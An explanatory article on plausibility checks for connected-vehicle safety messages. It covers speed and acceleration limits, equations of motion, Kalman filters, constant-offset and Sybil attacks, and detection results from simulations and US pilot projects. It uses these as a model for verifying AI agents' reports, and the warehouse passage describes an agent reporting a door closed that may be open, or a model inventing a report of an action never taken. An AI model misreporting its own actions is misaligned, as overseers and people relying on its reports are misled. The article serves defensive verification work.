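# Plausibility checks on vehicle safety messages as a model for verifying the claims of AI agents

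## Why a signed vehicle message or an AI agent's report can still be false

Plausibility checking tests a message against what is physically possible, so that the receiver does not have to rely on the sender's word. Engineers developed it for connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed by radio several times a second and warn their drivers or brake based on what other vehicles broadcast. A digital signature on a broadcast shows that it came from an authorized vehicle, but not that the vehicle is at the stated position. People who deploy AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools or commanding devices, and then reports what it did. The report may be wrong even when nobody doubts which agent sent it.

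### What a safety message contains

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication connects vehicles by radio with each other, with roadside units such as traffic lights, and with other road users. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues, 2022) cites the US road safety regulator's estimate that links between vehicles could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 accidents and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year.

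Carmakers have so far put even the technology's most basic function, the regular broadcast of position and motion, into only a small number of production vehicles, according to *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (Arockiasamy and Vinel, 2026). China has the most ambitious government program, but only around 4% of vehicles there were equipped in 2025, according to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026). CARIAD's *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) reports that Volkswagen had built 2.3 million equipped cars in Europe by late 2025, though the driver has to switch the function on. Much of what researchers know about checking these messages therefore comes from simulations and pilot projects.

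In the United States, the regular broadcast is the Basic Safety Message (BSM). *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications* (Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues, 2022) lists its fourteen required fields. A temporary identifier, a running counter and a time stamp link each message to a sender and a time. Latitude, longitude and elevation give the position, and another field gives how accurate the sender expects that position to be. The motion fields are speed, heading, steering wheel angle, gear state, brake status and a set of accelerations that includes the yaw rate (how fast the vehicle is turning about its vertical axis). The last field gives the vehicle's length and width. The standard requires ten of these messages a second. Europe's counterpart, the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), has similar contents, but a vehicle sends it at intervals ranging from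 a tenth of a second to a full second, sooner if its position, speed or heading has changed enough.

Every required field is a number or a code, and the message includes no image or radar echo to support these values. But the fields overlap, since a vehicle's successive positions imply its speed. Much of plausibility checking depends on that overlap.

Receiving vehicles feed the messages to programs called safety applications. One gives a forward collision warning when the receiver is likely to run into the back of a vehicle ahead. Another warns of hard braking by a vehicle ahead in the same or an adjacent lane. In the version that Andrade Salazar and colleagues describe, it responds to a reported deceleration of 3.92 m/s² or more, about 40% of gravitational acceleration. A third warns that a vehicle may be about to cross the receiver's path at an intersection. Others cover left turns, lane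 changes and blind spots.

A false message can trigger a safety warning when there is no danger. If the car in front reports a lower speed than its real one, the computed time to collision shrinks, the warning sounds and the driver behind brakes for no reason. Andrade Salazar and colleagues also describe an attack on a driver who is waiting to turn left while another vehicle blocks the view of oncoming traffic. A car behind the obstruction misreports its motion, so the waiting driver gets a warning and does not turn, and a queue builds up. This is a problem for V2X in general, because it is most useful when a hazard is out of sight and the driver cannot check the warning by looking.

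### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single character of the message has changed. In V2X, an authority issues each vehicle a pair of keys and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a valid participant. The vehicle attaches a signature and its certificate to every message, so a receiver can verify the message without any further exchange. Both the American and the European standards work this way (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016, *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*).

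The arrangement keeps out anyone with a radio but no keys. A time stamp in each message gives some protection against people who record old messages and resend them. Vehicles use short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, which do not normally reveal the owner and make it harder to follow a car by its broadcasts. A valid signature therefore shows that some certified participant sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. The contents may still be false, because signatures and certificates "do not provide any guarantees on message correctness", according to the survey.

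Insiders, meaning anyone who can send messages with valid credentials, are best placed to exploit this. An attacker may copy the keys from the memory of their own car or an old communication unit. Manufacturers can prevent copying by storing the keys in a tamper-resistant chip that signs messages but never releases the keys. However, attackers can still manipulate the software that hands messages to the chip, and the chip cannot tell a true position from an invented one, so it signs both. Moving all the software onto trusted hardware would raise costs and slow down updates, and van der Heijden and colleagues point out that an attacker could still tamper with a sensor or inject false readings into the car's internal network. That network is an easy target because the usual type, the CAN bus, has no authentication, as Yoshizawa and colleagues note.

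A signed message can also be false without an attacker. If a car's satellite receiver is off by thirty meters, the car will sign and send a position that is off by thirty meters. Better cryptography cannot help in any of these cases, because the error occurs before the message is signed.

### Misbehavior and the checks against it

Engineers use "misbehavior" to mean the sending of incorrect data by an authenticated participant, whether by fault or on purpose. Some authors reserve the word for malice, but the broader meaning suits the receiver's problem. A driver about to brake needs to know whether there is a stopped car ahead before knowing why someone reported one, and the data often would not reveal the motive anyway. In *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018), a public collection of simulated attacks, one attacker sends random positions, which the paper describes as essentially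 what a broken GPS would produce.

There are two kinds of checks for misbehavior. A plausibility check compares a report with a model of what is physically possible, so a car that claims to be moving at 500 m/s fails regardless of what other cars report. A consistency check compares a report with other reports, often from other senders. If forty cars on a stretch of highway report walking pace and one car among them reports 50 m/s, that report is suspect, even though a car can travel that fast.

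Consistency checks usually need most nearby senders to be honest, but one attacker with many pseudonyms can create a false majority of nonexistent cars (a Sybil attack). Several attackers working together around a victim could even get the honest reports rejected. A plausibility check works on one sender at a time and needs no honest neighbors, but its accuracy depends on its model, and a sender who knows the check's limits can keep false reports within them.

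Most checks compute a residual, the difference between a reported value and the value that other data predict or imply. Suppose a car reports a speed of 20 m/s, but its last two positions are 3 meters and 0.1 seconds apart, which implies 30 m/s. The residual is then 10 m/s. The check accepts residuals up to a set threshold, so it would reject this message if the threshold were 5 m/s and accept it if the threshold were 15 m/s.

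A threshold close to zero would often reject messages from honest cars, because position measurements are noisy. An error of half a meter between two messages sent a tenth of a second apart changes the implied speed by 5 m/s. A looser threshold would let some false messages pass, and nobody has found a setting that avoids both problems.

Three easily confused figures describe how well a check works. For example, if 100 of 10,000 messages are false, a check might reject 90 of the false messages and 99 of the 9,900 correct ones.

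| Measure | Question it answers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of the false reports did the check reject? | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False positive rate | What share of the correct reports did it wrongly reject? | 99 of 9,900, or 1% |
| Precision | What share of the rejected reports were really false? | 90 of 189, or 48% |

More than half of this check's alarms are wrong, even though its false positive rate is only 1%, because correct messages are so much more common than false ones. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is an even worse guide than the false positive rate, because a check that accepted everything would score 99% here. This is why van der Heijden and colleagues argue in *VeReMi* for reporting precision and recall together. The number of wrong rejections also grows with traffic. With a hundred cars in range, each sending ten messages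 a second, a 1% false positive rate means about ten wrongly rejected messages every second.

### The loading door

Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse at night. At ten o'clock it has to shut the loading door and hand over to the alarm system. It sends the command and reports, "The loading door is closed." The alarm arms, and the guard skips that side of the building on his round. The door frame has a magnetic contact switch that changes state when the door meets it, and a camera covers the loading bay.

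The building's software can authenticate the agent, so the log will show which agent sent the report and when, but the door may still be open. Perhaps the motor accepted the command and then jammed against a pallet, and the agent mistook the acknowledgment for confirmation that the door had closed. The agent may have read a status from before the command, or addressed the wrong door. Or the underlying model may have generated the report without the agent sending any command. All of these are misbehavior as vehicle engineers use the term, and the guard can treat them alike without first deciding whether an AI system can lie.

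The vehicle checks have fairly direct counterparts here. If the door needs twenty seconds to come down, a report that it closed three seconds after the command is implausible on its own. If a forklift robot reports driving out through the same door a minute later, the two reports are inconsistent. The instruments allow a more direct test. If the camera software estimates a 40-centimeter gap under a door that should show none, the residual is 40 centimeters. A threshold of a few centimeters would allow for a blurred picture. A false positive occurs when the software mistakes a strip of shadow for a gap and rejects a true report.

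If the agent based its report on the door contact, comparing the report with the contact shows only that the agent copied the reading correctly. If the contact were stuck in the "closed" position, the agent would report an open door as closed and the report would still pass the check, much as a car can sign a message that already contains a bad satellite fix. The camera provides a better check because its faults, such as a dirty lens, are unrelated to a stuck switch.

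The warehouse and the road both have an authenticated sender, a report on which others act, and a state of the world that instruments can measure. In their survey, Van der Heijden and colleagues argue that checking content works for vehicles because there are few message formats, the data are public and seldom encrypted, and the contents relate directly to physical events. Ordinary computer networks mostly lack these properties, but the researchers expect some of the methods to transfer to other cyber-physical systems, their term for large networks of devices with sensors and actuators. A warehouse full of door contacts and cameras looks like a modest example.

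Applying these checks to the AI agent in charge of the warehouse is an analogy that needs its own evidence. The vehicle researchers tested their checks on recorded and simulated traffic, which can show that a check catches a false speed but not how often an agent misreports a door. A car puts its speed in a fixed field, whereas an agent writes a sentence, which somebody has to turn into a typed claim (this door, closed, at this time) before a program can test it. A car also sends ten overlapping messages a second, so a false speed has to agree with the positions in many messages. The agent may report only once, at the end of the job, which leaves little to compare the report against, so checking it depends far more on the door contact and the camera.

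## How limits on motion expose a false vehicle report

A receiver can test a vehicle's report in stages, first checking single numbers and then whether the numbers are consistent with each other. ETSI (2020), the European telecommunications standards body, sorts the checks into four levels in a preparatory study on misbehavior. Level 1 checks use one message, level 2 checks use successive messages from the same sender, level 3 adds a map, and level 4 adds the receiver's own sensors.

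Andrade Salazar and colleagues built the V2X Core Anomaly Detection System (VCADS), which checks individual messages and sequences of messages without using a map or sensors. It processes each message before the safety applications store it. VCADS only flags suspect fields, and the applications then drop those fields or the whole message.

### Limits on single fields

A message that arrives by radio must have come from within radio range, so a car that claims to be five kilometers away is misreporting its position. By default, VCADS accepts positions up to 300 m from the receiver. It limits the difference in height to 127 m, the height gained over 300 m of road on a 25° slope. The 300 m limit is an engineering choice, and accurate messages sometimes travel further. In *VeReMi*, van der Heijden and colleagues describe reception from 700 m as unlikely but not impossible. The shorter limit rejects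 some true reports about distant cars, but the receiving car rarely needs to brake for those.

Andrade Salazar and colleagues found no physical equation that limits a car's speed tightly enough to be useful, so they based their maximum on legal speed limits. They added 4 m/s to the highest limit in the United States, 85 mph (38 m/s), to get 42 m/s. ETSI proposes 70 m/s for passenger cars. A true report of 50 m/s (180 km/h) from a car on a German autobahn would therefore pass ETSI's check but fail the 42 m/s one. Even in the United States, a report of 45 m/s may come from a speeding driver, and nearby drivers have good reason to want that report.

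A car's acceleration has a physical limit. A car speeds up, brakes and corners by pushing against the road through its tires, and the tires slip once the force exceeds the car's weight times the friction coefficient μ. The maximum acceleration is therefore μg, where g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². Andrade Salazar and colleagues suggest 1.0 as a value for μ, but they base their limit on the fastest production cars, which they take to reach 26.83 m/s (60 mph) in 2.65 seconds. That gives a limit of 10.12 m/s² and implies a μ of 1.03. They use the same limit for braking and cornering.

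This limit may be slightly too strict. The same researchers report that a Tesla Model S can reach 60 mph in 2.3 seconds under ideal conditions, which is an average of 11.7 m/s². ETSI assumes 2.3 seconds to 100 km/h, which gives a limit of 12 m/s². Both limits are far too high on ice, and a receiver with data on road conditions could lower μ to match. Vertical acceleration is harder to limit, because a pothole or speed bump can push a true reading past any limit derived from the slope of the road.

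Friction also limits how fast a car can turn. In a curve of radius R, the tires keep their grip up to a speed of √(μgR). With a radius of 7.62 m and a μ of 0.72, the limit is a little over 7 m/s, and a car at that speed rotates by about 1 radian (58°) a second.

The steering limit of 65° comes from the geometry of the linkage that turns the front wheels. A driver can turn the steering wheel much further, so the limit applies only if the sender reports the angle of the front wheels. VCADS flagged steering angles of up to 189° in messages recorded in Arlington, Virginia. Some of those messages may have correctly reported the angle of the steering wheel, which can turn that far.

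The width limit of 2.6 m comes from a 1976 US law. Andrade Salazar and colleagues also use this figure to limit the position error a sender may state, because with a larger error the receiver cannot tell which lane the car is in.

| Field | Limit in VCADS | Origin of the number | ETSI's limit for passenger cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Within 300 m of the receiver | Engineering: the range set for the safety applications | None |
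| Speed | 42 m/s | Law: highest US speed limit plus a margin | 70 m/s |
| Acceleration and braking | 10.12 m/s² | Physics of tire friction, with the number taken from the fastest cars | 12 m/s² |
| Steering angle | 65° | Engineering: steering geometry | Curve radius of at least 3.9 m |
| Yaw rate | About 1 radian per second | Physics of tire friction, combined with the turning circle | 1.5 radians per second |
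| Width | 2.6 m | Law | None |
| Stated position error | 2.6 m | Engineering: needed to identify the lane | None |

ETSI's study adds that motorcycles, buses and trucks need their own limits. The receiver therefore has to know the vehicle's type, which it usually learns from the sender.

Limits on single fields reject only gross errors. A parked car could report a speed of 40 m/s and pass all of them. Few speeds and accelerations broke the limits in the recordings that Andrade Salazar and colleagues analyzed, and the researchers suggest tightening the limits. For example, the limit on reported speed could depend on the receiver's own speed, since vehicles on the same road tend to travel at similar speeds. But this could reject reports from a stationary car on a fast road, which differs most from the traffic around it and is where a collision warning is most valuable.

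### Checks between fields and between messages

The parked car fails the check when its second message arrives, because its position has not changed. VCADS tests such relations with five standard equations of motion. In the table, s is the distance along the road, v is the speed, a is the average acceleration between two messages and Δt is the time between them. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later message.

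| Equation | What the receiver derives |
|---|---|
| s₂ = s₁ + ½(v₁ + v₂)Δt | Position, from both speeds |
| s₂ = s₁ + v₁Δt + ½aΔt² | Position, from the earlier speed and the acceleration |
| s₂ = s₁ + v₂Δt − ½aΔt² | Position, from the later speed and the acceleration |
| v₂ = v₁ + aΔt | Speed, from the acceleration and the time |
| v₂² = v₁² + 2a(s₂ − s₁) | Speed, from the acceleration and the distance |

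The messages give latitude and longitude, so the receiver first converts each pair of positions into a distance in meters. It then applies the threshold to every derived value:

|reported value − derived value| ≤ threshold

Suppose a car reports a speed of 25 m/s. One second later it reports 26 m/s, at a point 60 m further on. Each message passes the checks on individual fields. But covering 60 m in one second takes an average speed of 60 m/s, which is 34 m/s more than the higher of the two reported speeds.

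Van der Heijden and colleagues call this comparison the simple speed check. They tried thresholds from 2.5 to 25 m/s, and the example fails at all of them. It also fails the other equations. With speeds of 25 and 26 m/s, the car should have moved 25.5 m. To cover 60 m from a starting speed of 25 m/s, it would have had to accelerate at 70 m/s², about seven times the friction limit.

Suppose the second message also reports braking at 4 m/s², just enough to set off the hard-braking warning in the cars behind. If the car had braked at that rate for the whole second, its speed would have fallen from 25 to 21 m/s, but the message reports 26 m/s. The residual of 5 m/s exceeds only the strictest threshold, 2.5 m/s.

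Andrade Salazar and colleagues compared a car's reported speed with two derived speeds, one calculated from acceleration and time and the other from acceleration and distance, during a minute of real driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. With genuine reports, the average difference was less than 0.1 m/s. After the researchers inserted eleven false reports of hard braking, it rose to 2.4 m/s for the speed based on time and 1.1 m/s for the speed based on distance.

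A residual shows that two fields disagree, but not which is wrong. In the example with the 60 m jump, the two reported speeds are close, so the position is more likely to be wrong. An attacker who changes all the related fields to match can still pass the check.

Other pairs of fields allow simpler tests. A car that reports a heading of due north should not have moved east since its last message. If it reports a yaw rate of 10° a second, its heading should change by about 10° over the next second. VCADS also compares the acceleration with the state of the brakes and the gearbox, and it flagged a few messages from cars that reported moving in neutral. Such a car may be coasting, so this test can flag a true report.

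Van der Heijden and colleagues also tested the distance-moved check, which rejects a message if the sender has moved less than a minimum distance since the previous one. They tried minimums from 1 to 25 m. The check catches a sender who keeps repeating one position to fake a stopped car. It doesn't catch senders who report random positions, which are nearly always far apart, and it rejects accurate messages from cars waiting at a red light. The researchers concluded that it suits only very specific attacks.

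An honest car can also fail the simple speed check when it brakes. If a car slows steadily from 15 to 8 m/s in one second, it covers 11.5 m, so its implied speed is 11.5 m/s, but its latest message gives 8 m/s. The residual of 3.5 m/s exceeds the strictest threshold. Van der Heijden and colleagues saw this happen in *VeReMi* when cars braked for traffic lights, partly because the simulated cars sent only one message a second. If the braking is steady, comparing the implied speed with the average of the two reported speeds, as the first equation in the table does, removes the error.

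All these comparisons require knowing which messages came from the same vehicle and in what order. Andrade Salazar and colleagues could not run them on recordings from Wyoming because the messages had no time stamps.

### How measurement noise sets the threshold

The simple speed check is sensitive to noise because it divides position errors by the time between messages. Suppose each position has an independent random error along the road with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 1.5 m. The distance between two positions includes both errors, so its error has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 m, or about 2.1 m. The implied speed is then typically wrong by about 2.1 m/s if the messages are one second apart, and by about 21 m/s if they are a tenth of a second apart.

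The threshold has to allow for errors larger than the typical one. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within two standard deviations, so to accept 95% of honest messages, the check would need a threshold of about 4 m/s at one message a second and about 42 m/s at ten. The entire range of speeds that VCADS allows is 42 m/s, so at ten messages a second the check would reject hardly any false speeds.

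Over short intervals, speeds computed from real satellite positions are more accurate than they would be if the position errors were independent. Much of the error comes from causes that change slowly, such as signal delays in the atmosphere, so two fixes a tenth of a second apart tend to be wrong by nearly the same amount in the same direction. Subtracting one position from the other cancels the shared error. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the implied speed has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)) / Δt. A correlation of 0.99 reduces the standard deviation at a tenth of a second from 21 to 2.1 m/s.

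A receiver cannot rely on that figure everywhere. In *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, Ghaleb, Maarof and colleagues (2019) argue that positioning noise in traffic does not follow a fixed bell curve, because it varies with a vehicle's surroundings. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict where positioning is poor and too loose where it is good.

Comparing messages that are further apart reduces the effect of noise but makes honest reports from a braking car look less consistent. Under steady braking, the average speed implied by the change in position exceeds the latest reported speed by half the deceleration times the interval. For a car braking at 4 m/s², that gap is 0.2 m/s over a tenth of a second and 2 m/s over a full second.

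The choice of equation matters too. The residuals below 0.1 m/s in Ann Arbor came from equations that start from the previous speed and add the effect of the acceleration, so they never divide a position error by a short time. But these equations hardly respond to false positions. If a car reporting an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 25 m/s overstates the distance it has covered by 35 m, the speed derived from the last equation in the table changes by only about 1.3 m/s.

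Checks can also use the sender's own estimate of its position error. *CaTch* (Kamel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2019) includes this estimate, which earlier systems had ignored, in its plausibility and consistency checks. A car that states an error of 2 m gets more leeway than one that states half a meter. A dishonest sender could exaggerate the error to gain leeway, but a cap such as the 2.6 m in VCADS would limit how much it could gain.

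### Predicting the next message with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter is a method for estimating something that moves from a series of noisy measurements. It reduces the effect of noise by drawing on all of a vehicle's earlier messages instead of only the last one. In their survey, van der Heijden and colleagues describe it as the most common way to predict a vehicle's position. The receiver runs one filter for each vehicle nearby and goes through three steps whenever a message arrives:

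1. Predict. The filter uses its current estimate of the vehicle's position and speed to calculate where the vehicle should be now. It also calculates how uncertain this prediction is. The uncertainty grows with the time since the last message, because the driver may have braked or turned.
2. Compare. The filter subtracts the predicted position from the reported one. The receiver rejects the message if this residual, which engineers call the innovation, is too large.
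3. Update. If the receiver accepts the message, the filter moves its estimate part of the way toward the reported position.

The size of the update depends on how far the filter can trust each source:

new estimate = prediction + K × residual, with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the report. A noisy report has a large R and therefore a small K, so it barely shifts the estimate.

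Suppose the filter estimates that a car is at the 1,000 m mark of a road, moving at 25 m/s. It predicts that the car will be at 1,025 m one second later, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The car then reports 1,027 m, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. If the report is honest, the residual should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8 m, so a residual of 2 m is not unusual. K is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or about 0.31, and the new estimate is 1,025.6 m.

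If the car instead reports 1,060 m, as in the earlier example, the residual is 35 m, about 19 standard deviations. The receiver rejects the message and should not use it for the update, because the false report would move the estimate forward by almost 11 m and make the next false report look more plausible.

Dividing the residual by its expected size helps only if the filter has the right figure for the noise. Ghaleb and colleagues criticize an earlier Kalman-based system for assuming constant, bell-shaped noise and a fixed threshold. Their own method derives the threshold from current traffic. For each neighboring vehicle, the receiver keeps the recent residuals and calculates an upper limit for what is normal for that vehicle. A new message gets a score equal to this limit or to its own residual, whichever is larger. The receiver then compares the scores of all the vehicles nearby and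 rejects any message whose score exceeds

median + β × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. A few extreme scores hardly affect it. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and β sets how strict the check is. Suppose five cars on an open road have scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 m. With β at 3, the limit is 1.9 m. Between tall buildings, the same cars might have scores of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6.5 m. The limit would then rise to 9.4 m, so a score of 6 m, which would fail on the open road, would pass.

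This gives honest cars the leeway they need where reception is poor, but it also turns the test into a consistency check, which as usual requires an honest majority. Several attackers can raise the limit by raising their scores together.

Pseudonyms complicate tracking, because a vehicle that changes its identifier looks like a new one. *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021) has the receiver keep the filter from before the change and compare the first message under the new identifier with the predictions of all its filters. The closest prediction normally belongs to the same vehicle. According to the survey by van der Heijden and colleagues, pseudonyms are still useful, because a receiver can link them only while it stays near the vehicle, much as it could by following the vehicle on the road.

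Some researchers instead use a particle filter, which tracks many possible states of the vehicle at once. It better handles motion that does not follow simple linear equations, but Ghaleb and colleagues say it takes too much computation to run in real time in dense traffic.

### Why a constant offset goes undetected

Equations that compare positions use only the difference between them, so an error that is the same in every message cancels out. One of the simulated attackers in *VeReMi* adds 250 m to its position along one map axis and subtracts 150 m along the other in every message. Suppose its true positions, one second apart, are (1000, 400) and (1025, 400). It reports (1250, 250) and (1275, 250). Both pairs are 25 m apart, so the reported positions imply a speed of 25 m/s, which matches the true speed that the attacker also reports.

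The same holds for any offset d. If the true positions are p₁ and p₂, then

(p₂ + d) − (p₁ + d) = p₂ − p₁

If a vehicle adds the same offset to every position it reports, the distance moved, the direction of travel and the implied acceleration all stay the same. A Kalman filter does no better if the first message it receives already contains the offset. Its predictions then include the offset too, so the residual is the same as for an honest car and lowering the threshold cannot help. Van der Heijden and colleagues ran simulations in which up to 30% of the vehicles were attackers. At that level, in dense traffic, the distance-moved check had a precision of 30% against this attack at every threshold, no better than rejecting messages at random. The simple speed check did about as badly.

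Satellite positioning is usable for speed checks because its errors are correlated over time. When an honest receiver's error stays at 3 m for several seconds, subtracting one position from the next removes it. An offset is the extreme case of such an error, so the subtraction also removes an attacker's error of 292 m, the combined length of the two shifts.

The attacker has to avoid introducing the offset all at once while a receiver is tracking the car, because a jump of 292 m between messages a second apart would imply a speed of several hundred meters per second. The attacker can instead introduce it before coming within range, or build it up slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

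A delay can have much the same effect as a constant offset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) still includes the constant offset among its test attacks, along with correct but delayed messages. A car moving at 25 m/s that sends its data two seconds late appears 50 m behind its true position. The reported speed and position are equally old, so they agree with each other. The time stamp reveals the delay unless the sender replaces it with a fresh one.

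To detect a constant offset, the receiver needs something that ties the position to a fixed place. The 300 m limit sometimes catches the offset, depending on where the attacker is. If the attacker is beside the receiver, the false position is 292 m away and passes. If the attacker is 100 m away in the direction of the offset, the false position is 392 m away and fails. If the attacker is 100 m away in the opposite direction, the false position is 192 m away and passes.

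A map may show that the reported position lies inside a building or a lake, but a position offset onto a parallel road would pass. Ghaleb and colleagues also check whether two vehicles report occupying the same space, which is physically impossible. An overlap shows that one of the two reports is wrong but not which one, and an attacker can avoid overlaps by reporting a position on an empty stretch of road.

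European standards now cover both the simple checks and ways to combine them. ETSI (2023) sets out tests of whether equipment from different makers can detect false speeds, positions and accelerations. In ETSI's 2026 standard for reporting misbehavior, the receiving vehicle combines the results of all its checks with other data, such as maps and sensor readings, before treating a message as suspicious. A radar or camera with a view of the reported position could expose the offset directly.

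## Detection rates and false alarms in simulation and on real roads

Researchers cannot let cars broadcast false braking warnings on a busy highway to see whether other cars reject them, so almost every published detection rate comes from simulated attacks. Recordings from real roads instead show how often the checks reject genuine messages.

### Four checks against five simulated attackers

Until 2018, most research groups tested their detectors on private simulations and released neither data nor code, so nobody could tell whose detector was better. Van der Heijden and colleagues built *VeReMi* as a common test. They ran 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each 100 seconds long, and logged every message each car received, along with the sender's true position and speed. The simulations covered every combination of five kinds of attacker, three shares of attackers (10%, 20% and 30%)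 and three traffic densities, with five random repetitions of each. The smallest simulation had 35 cars and the largest had 519.

All five attackers falsify only their position. The table shows the precision and recall of the range limit, the simple speed check and the distance-moved check against each attacker.

| What the attacker reports | Range limit | Simple speed check | Distance-moved check |
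|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed position throughout | Good | Poor | Good |
| Its true position plus a constant offset | Depends on where the attacker is | Fails | Fails |
| Random positions anywhere in the area | Good if the limit is generous | Good | Fails |
| Its true position plus a new random offset each time, up to 300 m along each map axis | Weak | Fairly good with a strict threshold | Fails |
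| True positions at first, then one position repeated, as if the car had stopped | Weak | Fairly good with a strict threshold | Good in dense traffic |

The researchers also tried a sudden appearance warning, which rejects an unknown sender whose first message comes from close by, since cars normally approach from a distance. It did not beat the other checks in any scenario. Honest cars can also appear suddenly, for example from behind a building.

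No single check suffices, because each one tests a single relation and an attacker may leave that relation intact.

Average error rates also don't show which cars a check fails for. Van der Heijden and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how unevenly errors were spread across the receiving cars. A value of zero means that every car has the same error rate, whether that rate is 10% or 90%. When the attacker claimed a fixed position, the range limit had a high index for missed attacks because cars close to the claimed position could not detect that it was false. A different check could cover those cars. The distance-moved check had an index near zero against most of the attackers it missed. It failed for nearly every car, so changing its settings would not help much. The researchers concluded that the range limit and the speed check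 complement each other and that future work should combine detectors.

### What honest cars reported on four American roads

Andrade Salazar and colleagues applied the field limits of VCADS to 22.5 million messages from four US pilot projects. They attribute the failures they found to equipment and data quality, not to attackers.

| Site | Messages | Notable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor, Michigan | 13.1 million | Acceleration over the limit in 2,121 messages, speed in 48 |
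| Arlington, Virginia | 5.6 million | Steering angle over 65° in 1.62%; no stability control status in 31% |
| Wyoming | 3.8 million | Stated position error over 2.6 m in 38% |
| Tampa, Florida | 34,750 | Negative elevation in 99.78%; width over 2.6 m in 38% |

Tampa lies just above sea level, so the researchers suspected that badly calibrated altimeters had caused the negative height readings. But the readings may have been correct. Satellite receivers measure height from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface, which around Tampa is roughly 25 m above sea level. A car on a street 5 m above sea level would then correctly report about −20 m, and the mistake would be assuming that zero means sea level.

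The excessive widths may have a similar explanation. Some vehicles in Tampa reported widths of 3.1 m, which is above the legal limit of 2.6 m, but that limit excludes mirrors. A bus or truck at the limit could well measure 3.1 m with its mirrors.

In Wyoming, the failing messages reported an average position error of nearly 8 m, which is too large for a collision warning. A car with equally poor reception would have passed if it had reported an error of 1 m. Treating this failure as misbehavior therefore penalizes cars that report their errors accurately.

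Some values do look like faults. A few cars in Ann Arbor reported yaw rates of up to 326.59° a second, which is almost a full turn. The highest value in Wyoming was the same, which suggests a fault in the equipment or the encoding. The 48 excessive speeds in Ann Arbor, all above 94 mph, may be genuine, because a driver can reach that speed.

Missing data caused further failures. In Tampa, 99.77% of messages gave no lateral or vertical acceleration, and VCADS flagged the whole set of accelerations each time. A receiver needs to treat unavailable values differently from impossible ones, because a car without a sensor may still report its position correctly.

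The same limits rejected almost no messages in Ann Arbor and nearly all of them in Tampa. The Tampa sample is small, about as many messages as one car sends in an hour, so a few badly configured units could explain the high rejection rate. Even so, a receiver that dropped every message with a negative elevation would have ignored almost all the equipped cars in that recording.

### Attack tests on a minute of driving

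Andrade Salazar and colleagues took 545 messages from one car on an avenue in Ann Arbor and altered them to set off four kinds of false warning. They then used the checks between fields to find the altered messages. They summarize the detection rate as about 85% to 95% of attacks, though the rates for individual attacks vary more widely.

| False warning | Attacks detected | Correct messages wrongly rejected |
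|---|---|---|
| Hard braking ahead | 80% to 97% | About 20% |
| Forward collision | About 80% | 7% to 11% |
| Oncoming car during a left turn | 85% to nearly 100% | 0% to 3% |
| Crossing car at an intersection | 85% to 90% | About 2% |

The researchers detected 97% of the false hard-braking reports that claimed a deceleration of 13 m/s², but only 80% of those that claimed 4 m/s². The 80% rate is the most relevant, because a claim of 4 m/s² is enough to trigger the warning and an attacker has no reason to exaggerate. A false positive rate of 20% is also very high for a car that sends ten messages a second.

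These rates may be optimistic for other roads. The researchers chose Ann Arbor partly because its messages had the fewest errors, and they passed over Tampa because so many fields were missing or anomalous. They also read the rates from curves that cover many thresholds on the same 545 messages, so a threshold chosen in advance could do worse on another car.

### Larger collections of attacks

*VeReMi*'s original attackers don't falsify speed, heading or acceleration. In *VASP* (2023), Ansari, Petit and colleagues programmed 68 attacks that cover these fields and the vehicle's size, as well as attacks on particular safety applications. One attacker invents a car at the edge of radio range, makes it approach believably and then makes it brake hard in front of the victim. Others attack only occasionally and send true messages in between.

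The researchers rated detection as high if precision, recall and the F1 score were all at least 0.8. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The detectors published with *VeReMi* met this standard for 2 of the 68 attacks, those of F2MD (a later simulation framework) for 11, and the researchers' own for 37.

The comparison is lopsided because *VeReMi*'s detectors examine positions and had been tested on only five attacks. The 37 successes are also less impressive than they sound, because 15 of them involve a false length or width. Ansari and colleagues consider these attacks a low risk because other drivers can avoid an oddly large vehicle. Their detectors did well against only one of the six attacks on speed. Detection of the invented car that approaches and brakes reached only the middle band, from 0.6 to 0.8.

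Others have since built on this work. Shahriar, in *MisbehaviorX* (2024), used the same software to produce a labeled collection from simulated Boston traffic.

### Detectors that learn from labeled messages

Many recent detectors learn rules from messages labeled as true or false. A common source of these messages is the *VeReMi Extension* dataset of 2020, which contains sensor faults as well as attacks. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) lists 19 types of misbehavior in it, with 30% of the vehicles misbehaving. The messages come without labels, so each team has to label them by comparing what a car received with a file of true values.

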